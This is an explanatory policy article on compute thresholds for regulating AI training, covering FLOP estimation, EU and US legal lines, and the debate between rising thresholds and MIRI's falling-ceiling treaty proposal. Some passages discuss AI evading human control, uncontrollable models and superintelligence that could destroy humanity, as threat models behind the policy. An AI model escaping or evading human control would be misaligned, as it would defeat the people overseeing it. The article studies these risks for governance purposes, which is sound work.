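# Disagreement over AI training costs and how dangerous a given amount of training compute is

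## What training compute is and why laws draw lines in it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several governments impose extra requirements, such as notifying a regulator or undergoing safety tests, on models trained with more than a set number of operations. Policy researchers call this number a compute threshold. Some proposed treaties would go further and require a license for training above a threshold, or ban it.

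Two people can both believe that training gets cheaper every year and still disagree about where to set the compute threshold. One expects dangerous abilities to come within reach of ever smaller budgets, and so wants a low threshold that keeps falling. The other expects today's most advanced models to become ordinary products that many small firms can train, and so wants the threshold to rise before it covers nearly every developer.

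### Counting the operations

"Compute" can mean hardware (chips, data centres) or the amount of calculation the hardware performs. Thresholds use the second meaning. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, which engineers use to rate the speed of chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second is the car's speed. A slow cluster of chips running for a year can therefore use as much training compute as a fast one running for a month.

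For a language model, an outsider can estimate the total without seeing the machines:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) used to process each token, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) processed in training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of six.

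N needs some care. In a "dense" model every parameter works on every token. A mixture-of-experts model instead sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks, and only the active parameters cost anything. DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese developer, reported that its model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and that the main stage of training used 14.8 trillion tokens. So:

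6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give about 6 × 10^25. That mistake would put the model at six times the European Union's legal threshold of 10^25, when the correct figure is a third of the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the total parameter count in the formula only for dense models. Their general rule is to multiply the operations in one pass through the model by the number of passes, which means counting only the active parameters.

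A developer can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved. DeepSeek-V3's main training stage took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. In an example using the closely related H100, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation. With those assumptions, DeepSeek-V3's total is about 4.7 × 10^24 operations, more than 40% above the first estimate. The gap doesn't matter here because both figures are well below 10^25, but for a model close to the line it could decide which side the model falls on. The Commission asks only that a developer's estimate be accurate to within 30%.

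The law-journal article found that there is no agreed standard for which operations to count, and that estimates usually cover only the last full run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. The EU instead counts compute cumulatively. A developer that generates 100 synthetic examples with a model and trains on the best ten must include the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. The EU does not count failed experiments, even when engineers learned from them, or the training of a stronger "parent" model in distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

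Counting DeepSeek-V3's later training stages barely changes its total compute, because they added less than 5% to the chip time of the first stage. The rule on distillation can matter more. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from its R1 series, and under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the R1 model doesn't count toward V3's total.

### Why more compute has tended to give more capable models

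A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text and adjusting its parameters to reduce its error. With more parameters it can represent finer patterns, and with more data it trains on more examples of them. Both require more compute, so doubling the parameters and the tokens together quadruples the compute required. Researchers have found that prediction error falls along a regular curve as model size, data and compute grow, a pattern known as a scaling law. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but they warn that it is an observed regularity that may break down at scales nobody has tried.

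Legislators, though, care about capability, the ability to complete concrete tasks and solve problems in the world, which is only loosely connected to prediction error. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 that scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers reply that all-or-nothing scoring produces such jumps, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. The article argues that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a sum is either correct or it isn't. That seems fair, but whichever side is right, a regulator can't tell in advance from a FLOP count when a model will start getting the sums right.

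A smaller model can also take more compute to train than a larger one. Among the small models that the European Commission examined for its guidelines, one with 3.8 billion parameters was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another had only 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. That is nearly twice as much compute, and it puts only the smaller model above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

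Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year and that the largest runs have now probably passed 10^26 FLOP. At that pace, the largest runs would take about 17 months to go from one legal threshold to another ten times higher. In their chapter's summary, they project that training compute will grow 125-fold by 2030, but in the main text they project about 3,000-fold growth. These figures correspond to three and five years of fivefold annual growth.

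### The lines in law

Legislatures set thresholds by training compute partly because the dangers they fear are harder to write into law. The European Commission considered it infeasible to list the abilities that make a model "general-purpose", so it settled on compute as an imperfect proxy that developers can easily work out. The law-journal article adds that developers can estimate compute before training starts, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies without a special exemption, because a training run large enough to matter costs millions of dollars. The article recommends using a threshold as a first filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it.

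| Line (FLOP) | Where it stands | Date and status | What crossing it brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | European Commission guidelines under the EU AI Act | Issued July 2025; an indicative, non-binding criterion for duties that have applied since 2 August 2025 | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training data |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, Article 51 | Act adopted June 2024; duties apply since 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | Notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity |
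| 10^26 | US Executive Order 14110 | Signed 30 October 2023; since revoked by President Trump | Reporting to the federal government |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced models, also use 10^26.

The lower of the two European lines, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. It applies only to models that generate language, or images or video from text. Even so, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech falls outside the rules, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 can fall inside them.

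The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Act presumes a model above the upper line, 10^25, has capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, and so poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole Union market. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the same notice that its model lacks such capabilities, and if the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

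Enforcement of the EU's AI Act has only just begun. The European Commission made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, some of which concerned safety, security and outside evaluation of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By then the largest training runs had probably used more than ten times the compute set as the EU's upper threshold, which makes it harder to presume that a model just above 10^25 matches the most advanced ones. The Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold as technology develops. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

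### What "cheaper" can mean

The statement that training gets cheaper runs together two quantities, and any conclusion about danger needs a third.

The price of training a model to a given level of ability is the number of operations needed divided by the number a dollar buys. The first number, compute per unit of capability, falls as training methods and data improve. The second, operations per dollar, rises as chips improve or rental prices fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some ability takes 10^25 FLOP and a dollar buys 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so the price is $20 million. If chips then deliver twice as much per dollar and better methods cut the compute needed to a third, the price drops to about $3.3 million.

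Only one of those two changes affects whether the ability falls below a threshold set in FLOP. With cheaper chips, reaching the ability still takes 10^25 FLOP, though more developers can afford it. Better methods reduce the requirement to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer can reach the ability while staying well below a 10^25 threshold. A forecast that "costs will fall sixfold" is therefore not enough to work out the effect on a compute threshold unless it specifies how much of the fall comes from each source.

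Harm per unit of capability is the damage to expect once a model with a given ability exists. Much of it depends on things outside the training run, such as who can obtain the model and what defences are in place. For example, an ability to find flaws in software is more dangerous while the flaws remain unpatched. The laws also differ in which harms they cover. Executive Order 14110 named help for non-experts in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, along with powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control. The EU's notion of systemic risk is broader and includes a model's reach in the market and its effects on fundamental rights and society.

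The two people from the opening can agree on every figure about chips and algorithms and still disagree about this third quantity. A falling price is a reason to lower the line if an ability stays just as dangerous when it becomes cheap. But if society has adapted by the time small firms can afford the ability, it makes more sense to let it fall below the line and reserve scrutiny for new abilities.

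## The view that the line should rise with the largest models

A regulator who wants to catch new dangers early has to choose which models to examine before anyone knows which ones are dangerous. Defenders of a rising threshold would examine the largest models, find out what they can do, and raise the threshold once models of that size prove harmless. On this view, the threshold shows how far testing has progressed and isn't a judgment about which models are safe.

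*Training Compute Thresholds*, by Heim and Koessler (2024), two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the fullest defence of this view. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* makes much the same case to lawyers. Lennart Heim is an author of both, and also of the main argument about who reaches dangerous abilities first, so these works are less independent than they look. They are also more cautious than the view they support. Heim and Koessler write that it is "not obvious" which way a threshold should move over time.

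### A filter for dangers that haven't appeared yet

*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, makes the simplest version of the case. It appeared in the month after California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Newsom had asked whether rules should look at a system's actual risks instead. The article is about "anticipated" risks, which come from abilities that models lack today but may soon have, such as giving an amateur real help with a bioweapon. The most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so these abilities will probably appear first in the models that use the most.

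Leading developers also tend to produce models in waves of similar size and ability. A regulator can therefore place the line between waves, for example above GPT-4's compute and below that expected for GPT-5, and require tests of every model above it. If the tests find nothing dangerous, "we can raise the threshold again". If they find a danger, the regulator bases any restrictions on the test results, not the FLOP count.

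This rule is clear about what to do with the line after a test finds no danger, but not after a test finds one. In a footnote, Transformer sets aside the question of whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long term, since better algorithms will probably bring dangerous abilities to smaller models. The article therefore supports raising the line past sizes that tests have cleared, but not past a size at which a danger has been found.

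Heim and Koessler reach the same filter by thinking about costs. They argue that a threshold based on a crude but easily measured indicator should trigger only cheap duties that a regulator can later lift, and that anything more drastic should wait for a better indicator. Compute is a crude but easily measured indicator, so crossing the line would oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and perhaps to take precautions that it could drop if the tests found no problems. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks first whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if they do.

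Without a filter, regulators would have to ask for dangerous-capability tests on every new model. Transformer argues that only the largest companies could afford this, and that it would mean thousands of tests on models that could be expected to pose no risk. The article concedes that universal testing might catch some dangerous models that a filter would miss, but doesn't estimate how many. That number matters because a filter's value depends on how many dangerous models it misses.

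### What compute has to track

Heim and Koessler credit training compute with six useful properties:

- It tracks risk, because more compute tends to produce more capable models.
- It is cheap to measure.
- It is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model.
- A developer can estimate it before training, in time to protect the model against theft.
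- Outsiders can verify it. A cloud company can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.
- It tracks cost, so a high line spares developers who can't afford to comply. By their 2024 estimate, renting the chips for a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million.

Most of these properties would be nearly as true of a developer's electricity bill. Compute is worth regulating because of its link to risk, which Heim and Koessler call "the most important but also perhaps the most controversial" property. Compute correlates with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. Since all three correlations are loose, they accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk.

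A compute threshold that rises with the largest models can work even if training compute is only loosely related to danger. The first model with a new dangerous ability has to be among the largest of its time, but 10^26 FLOP doesn't have to correspond to any particular level of danger. A better training method that helps every developer equally doesn't change how their models rank.

Heim and Koessler rely on the ranking when they discuss post-training, the stages that follow the first large pass over the data. Post-training techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But Heim and Koessler doubt that a small model can use them to skip several generations, and they note that some of the techniques work better on larger models. They would therefore count only pre-training compute, whereas the EU also counts later stages.

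Ranking models by training compute fails if a moderate training run can produce an exceptionally capable model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that one way to do this is to use less compute for training and more each time the model runs. Transformer raises the same concern about OpenAI's o1 and suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning, or even for running the model.

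Specialised models may not fit the ranking. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, warn that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing bioweapons. A general threshold set at the frontier would not cover tools trained with so little compute.

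### Why the richest developers should meet new dangers first

For general-purpose models, Pilz and colleagues offer a reason to expect the ranking to last even while training gets cheaper. Let i be the money a developer spends on training compute, b the number of operations it buys, and p the performance of the resulting model on a technical measure such as prediction error. Then:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

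Because chips and training methods have improved, the same money buys a better model than it did before. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

This improvement lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance a developer can get for a given budget, which they call the performance effect. The biggest spenders benefit from the same improvements as everyone else, though discussions of falling costs tend to focus on access.

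Suppose a large AI company, a smaller firm and an individual each have a constant budget, and none of them can yet train a model with some dangerous ability X. As training becomes more efficient, the large company reaches X first. By the time the smaller firm reaches X, the large company has found a still more dangerous ability, Y. Eventually even the individual can afford X. Developers with less money always reach abilities that the richest developer has already had for a while.

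In their model, Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers have only the models they train themselves. They then relax each assumption. In reality, the largest developers have raised their spending fastest and keep many of their best methods secret, both of which lengthen their lead. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023.

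Cheaper training could have led companies to spend less. The research group Epoch AI says in *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* that the effect depends on how easily AI can replace other things that companies buy. If AI can replace them easily, companies shift more of their spending to it as it gets cheaper.

The argument is weaker without the last assumption. When a company publishes a model's parameters, or a thief steals them, others get the ability without paying for training, and the delay disappears. Smaller developers can also catch up on tasks where performance can't improve much further. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now gives little advantage on that task.

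Pilz and colleagues drew their curves to illustrate the reasoning, not to fit data. The argument implies the order in which developers reach an ability, but not how much time separates them.

### From the order of arrival to a rising line

Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest spenders can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time", but they don't recommend raising any legal threshold. Their conclusion supports a rising line only if the threshold should keep applying to just those spenders, which a fixed number won't do. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every two years. If so, a run of 10^25 FLOP that cost $7 million in 2024 will cost less than $1 million by about 2030. A line fixed at 10^25 would then cover many startups and perhaps some universities, while the newest dangers would emerge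 in runs hundreds or thousands of times larger.

A regulator can update the line manually, or a law can tie it to the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler mention a line set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. They also read the EU's AI Act as meant to target a changing set of models, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced" models.

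The version of SB 1047 that California's legislature passed covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP and the compute cost more than $100 million, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. At the prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Each fall in the price of compute would have raised the effective threshold without a new vote.

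Some reasons for raising the threshold are safer than others. A regulator can exempt models of a certain size with little added risk if tests show they are harmless, and can worry less about an ability once society has learned to cope with it. But cheaper chips don't make a model at the old threshold any safer, and Heim and Koessler acknowledge that regulators who raise the threshold only to limit paperwork and oversight costs accept more risk to society.

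### Time to adapt

Once tests have found a dangerous ability, the case for letting it fall below the line depends on developers and governments adapting before it spreads from a leading developer to malicious or irresponsible groups. Heim and Pilz call this interval the "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*. During it, the developer can warn governments and use its stronger models to find and help repair software flaws before attackers use weaker models to exploit them. Governments can also guard the physical steps that a model can't perform for an attacker, for instance by having DNA synthesis companies screen orders.

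Raising the line shortens the time during which every new model with the ability gets scrutiny. Suppose an ability first appears in a run of 10^26 FLOP, while the threshold stands at 10^25, and suppose better methods cut the compute needed for it to a third each year (an invented rate). The ability slips under the threshold after t years, where

t = ln(k) / ln(a × g)

Here k is the ratio of the compute first needed for the ability to the threshold, in this case 10. Methods improve by a factor of a each year, and the threshold rises by a factor of g. If the threshold stays fixed, g is 1 and the compute needed falls below it after about 25 months. If the threshold rises fivefold a year, matching the growth in the largest runs that Bengio and colleagues estimate, this takes about 10 months.

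At that point, the ability would still take nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost more than $25 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. A well-funded company or a government could afford that, but a lone criminal couldn't. Scrutiny would therefore lapse well before the ability became cheap, and whether this is acceptable depends on what defenders have done in the meantime.

Pilz and colleagues warn that without rigorous testing, some dangerous abilities will be discovered only after a model is widely available, which may give defenders a late start. They also doubt that defence is always possible. In biology, even a very capable model may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a slightly weaker one. And if models above a certain level turn out to be uncontrollable, the leading companies may sensibly refuse to deploy them, but falling costs will keep increasing the number of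 others who can build one. For such cases, Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of restricting development and spread, including moratoria on particular lines of research. Their argument doesn't support raising the line past an ability that can't be defended against or controlled.

### The same ability two years later

The main objection is that a rising line can exclude dangerous models. Suppose the largest models of 2026 can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and regulators scrutinise them closely. By 2028 a much cheaper model can do the same, but the line has risen and the cheaper model falls below it. The pathogen is as deadly as before, and more people can train a model that helps to make it.

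*Small models, big threats* (2026) raises a related problem with models of under 30 billion parameters. It studies campaigns of societal harm that take only modest compute to launch, and argues that this complicates safety frameworks built around high-compute models. Its size limit is in parameters, but the corresponding training compute can be estimated. Training a dense 30-billion-parameter model on 36 trillion tokens, as many as the most heavily trained small model in the European Commission's comparison, takes about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is already below the EU's current upper line.

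Heim and Koessler accept part of the objection, writing that a threshold below the frontier could be warranted if society doesn't adapt quickly enough to more capable models. But they deny that the line must fall as fast as algorithms improve. That rate is an upper limit, and better defences could justify lowering the line more slowly, leaving it where it is, or even raising it.

A legislature could instead keep a second, lower line beneath the rising one. The EU already has one at 10^23 FLOP, and the revoked US executive order paired its general threshold of 10^26 with one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It is hard to decide what the lower line should require. Documentation and a copyright policy won't stop anyone from making a pathogen, while full safety tests would bring back the burden on small developers that a rising line was meant to remove. Heim and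 Koessler are unsure that the biological line made sense. Specialised biology tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so the line could cover many developers, and there is little evidence on how well compute predicts what these tools can do.

Another approach is to use compute only to select models for a closer look, and to base safety measures on their measured abilities. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. It works well for large models, but small models below the compute threshold are never tested. Transformer suggests extending the duty to test to any model with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, as versions of SB 1047 did, but admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". A developer might not know whether the duty applies until it has tested its model. A lighter duty seems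 more workable, in which smaller developers could check for a specific dangerous ability once tests of frontier models have found it.

The European Commission could cover some of the rest by using its power to designate individual models below the line. It can consider a model's training data, measured capabilities and number of users, among other things, and the AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. That helps with a cheap model that becomes popular, but much less with one that a few malicious people download. If the model's parameters are public, the Commission can impose duties on the developer but can't recall the copies.

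## The view that the line should be low and fall as training gets cheaper

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms became more efficient. If the ceiling rose instead, developers could build each new generation of models and then find out what it can do. Researchers at MIRI think that is too late to discover that a model is dangerous, because nobody can recall it once copies exist.

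To keep an ability permanently out of reach, the compute ceiling has to fall as fast as methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the ceiling must also drop to a third each year. In the earlier formula for when an ability will fit under the ceiling, t = ln(k) / ln(a × g), this means setting g to 1/a, which makes the denominator zero, so the ability never fits. A low but fixed ceiling only delays the ability. At that rate of improvement, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will fit under a fixed ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about four years.

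### The three lines in MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI turned the idea into a draft treaty in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their main concern is artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They also worry about cyberattacks and bioweapons, but think humanity could probably survive those.

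The draft sets three lines:

- **10^24 FLOP:** nobody may train a model with more than this.
- **10^23 FLOP:** nobody may use more than this for post-training, which here includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement.
- **10^22 FLOP:** anyone planning a run between this and 10^24 must first hand over the code, the data and a compute estimate. Inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the site, must approve the run in writing and check that it uses only methods on an approved list.

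Below 10^22, developers need no permission. People may go on using existing models of any size.

The proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP is slightly below the training compute of models that were close to the state of the art when Scher and colleagues wrote, such as DeepSeek-V3. They expected models below this line to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and wanted a buffer against better algorithms. A companion post, MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, estimates that such a run costs about a million dollars and assumes that the agreement would take one or two years to come into force. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a legal run could by then match a model that takes between 3 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train today. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the buffer could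 be largely gone by the time the ban begins.

The post-training line addresses models that already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, many with public parameters. Governments can't stop people from running these models, but Scher and colleagues think they can stop anyone from making large changes to them.

Scher and colleagues set the monitoring line at 10^22 operations because models trained with that much compute had so far looked innocuous and because hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. The largest cluster that the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would take about a week to perform that many operations and two years to reach the banned 10^24. Inspectors would test models in the monitored range to learn whether methods were improving despite the agreement and whether the lines should move.

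The draft doesn't contain a schedule for lowering its limits on training compute. A technical body proposes changes, and its director can make an urgent one immediately, but that change lapses after thirty days unless the United States and China both approve it. Either country could therefore keep the limits where they are while better methods let developers do more with the same compute. This is a serious weakness because the plan depends on the limits falling.

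### Choosing a number without knowing where danger begins

MIRI says "nobody knows" how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could do AI research by itself. Scaling laws don't help much because they predict a model's error rather than its abilities, and they hold only while methods and data stay the same. MIRI thinks that tests of existing models are also too unreliable to show how close those models are to being dangerous.

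MIRI acknowledges that these thresholds are a gamble. The ban depends on 10^24 FLOP being too little to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts. The monitoring threshold depends on 10^22 FLOP remaining too little even if some people secretly keep improving those methods.

MIRI would rather risk setting the line too low than too high, because the world would then go without some useful AI only until governments raised it. If the line is too high, there may be no chance to correct the mistake. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right thing to do is brake.

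The comparison can be written as a rough inequality. Suppose a government is choosing between a ban at 10^24 and one at 10^26. Let p be the probability that the danger begins somewhere between them, H the harm if it does, and B the benefit lost by choosing the lower line. The lower line is better if

p × H > B

If H is human extinction, even a small p is enough to justify the lower line. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other field. But that 10% is the chance of catastrophe from AI development as a whole, and p covers only the part that a ban at 10^24 would prevent and a ban at 10^26 would not. Someone who expects the danger to begin at 10^28 can accept the 10% estimate and still see little reason to prefer the lower line.

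The inequality also doesn't determine how low the line should be, since it could justify lowering it from 10^24 to 10^22, and then to 10^20. MIRI goes no lower than 10^24 because it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that doesn't substantially raise the risk of catastrophe, and thinks too low a line would waste "a huge amount of value". The choice of 10^24 therefore depends on a judgment about AI's benefits as well as its dangers, and MIRI says it isn't tied to the exact figure.

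Supporters of a rising line would rely on society adapting to a dangerous ability before it spreads. Scher and colleagues doubt that this will work every time. Some technologies favour the attacker, and biological weapons may be one of them. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in computer security, AI systems could for a time be able to attack infrastructure that nobody has yet secured. This is a good argument against letting every ability fall below the line once it is a few years old, but a weaker one for setting the line at 10^24, because it doesn't identify how much compute it takes to produce the first ability that society can't adapt to in time.

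### Why a dangerous model can't be taken back

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, another member of MIRI's team, asks the more modest question of whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so later. He builds his answer around the draft agreement, but for now he recommends preparation, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, rather than an immediate halt.

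Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
- It can substantially help to develop a model that causes such harm.
- Someone could modify it so that it causes such harm.
- Someone could modify it so that it helps to develop such a model.

This definition is much wider than the draft's definition of superintelligence. A model that is good at AI research but otherwise harmless could qualify, and so could a weaker one that somebody could train further into a good AI researcher. A model will probably meet one of the four conditions well before any model can do the damage itself, so the wider definition lowers the line.

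It also makes the line harder to place, because it is unclear how much help counts as "substantial". Barnett concedes that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could set off the development of a catastrophically dangerous one. Yet his plan lets people keep running existing models on the ground that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If a model already in use met his second condition, governments would have to supervise how people use it, which the plan is meant to avoid.

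Supervising the use of a model is harder than supervising its training because running a model takes far less hardware. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards.

Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, even if the developer were honest. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which is easy to copy. Ordinary training also creates many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and save its state at intervals. A government could demand tamper-proof records of these copies, but someone, most easily the developer, might still extract the parameters by measuring physical signals from the hardware. A rival state couldn't confirm that every copy was gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, and concludes that the developer of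 a dangerous model would need to be monitored from then on. A copy might already have left before that monitoring began.

The strongest reason to set the line below the amount of training compute that is dangerous, instead of at it, is that a rising line requires someone to train the first dangerous model before tests can reveal the danger. If the danger is that the model could help an amateur with a pathogen, the developer can restrict access to it while governments prepare. But restricting access may not reassure rival governments that must trust each other not to use the model. The argument is therefore stronger for a treaty between rivals than for a domestic safety law.

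### Why a falling line also needs limits on research

Cheaper training creates two problems for a ban. A dangerous model may eventually need less compute than the ban allows, and governments would then have to lower the line. It may also need so little that somebody can train it on hardware too small for inspectors to notice, and then lowering the line doesn't help. Barnett's extreme case is a dangerous model that anyone can train on one consumer graphics chip.

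He cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. MIRI's draft would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and begin monitoring at 10^22, a hundred times lower. At the slow rate, an ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take less than 10^22, and need no approval, after about four years. At the fast rate, this would take about 13 months.

Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold. At threefold a year, that is nearly two years of progress. Governments could plan for a steady decline, but another jump might make the line obsolete before they could meet to change it.

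Scher et al. and Barnett both conclude that a compute limit has to come with limits on research. The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading a training run over many small sites. Countries couldn't fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

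Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Barnett adds that a secret state programme would struggle to recruit leading researchers without anyone noticing. But he also points out that researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and that interviewing people would achieve little once AI systems could do the research.

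Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that the alternative is worse. If research continued freely, the line would have to keep falling until governments were monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. This reply works against someone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence without limits on research, but not against someone who would accept a ban that works for only a few years.

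The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a loose precedent. It made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private researchers produced it. Scher and colleagues note that it remains unresolved whether applying the Act to private work is constitutional. AI research would also be harder to restrict than weapons design, because a technique that cuts the cost of training a medical model may do the same for a general one. The draft leaves such cases to a division of its technical body.

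### What other proposals chose

Other plans for international agreements have put their lines anywhere from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) together review most of these plans.

The earliest plans date from 2023. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international body certify how countries regulate civilian AI. Tolga Bilge drafted a Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty for a global compute cap. Miotti set out a wider programme in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a paper that first appeared in October 2023. Later plans came from the campaign group PauseAI, from Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues in *Building the Pause Button*, and from Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*. Miotti and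 Bilge also wrote *A Narrow Path* with two others.

| Proposal | Date | Oversight or licensing begins (FLOP) | Ban begins (FLOP) | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's treaty | 2023 | 10^21 | See below | Scholefield and colleagues |
| Trager and colleagues | 2023 | 10^24 | None listed | Scholefield and colleagues |
| Bilge's treaty | 2023 | 10^23, with development above it in a joint international laboratory | 2.5 × 10^25 | Scholefield and colleagues |
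| *Taking control* | October 2023; text dated September 2025 | A lower "danger threshold", without a number | 10^24, except for an international consortium | The proposal itself |
| PauseAI | 2024 | 10^25 | None listed | Scholefield and colleagues |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2024; edition of April 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | Koopmanschap and Barten |
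| *Building the Pause Button* | 2025 | None listed | 10^25 | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| MIRI's draft agreement | November 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | The proposal itself |

The proposed lines differ partly because they trigger different things, and a line that triggers an audit can sensibly be lower than one that triggers a ban. Scholefield and colleagues list Miotti and Wasil's 10^21 among the points at which regulation begins, but the treaty's main provision is a ban above a cap, so it is hard to say which kind of line 10^21 is. Without it, the bans still range from 10^24 to 10^27, a factor of a thousand.

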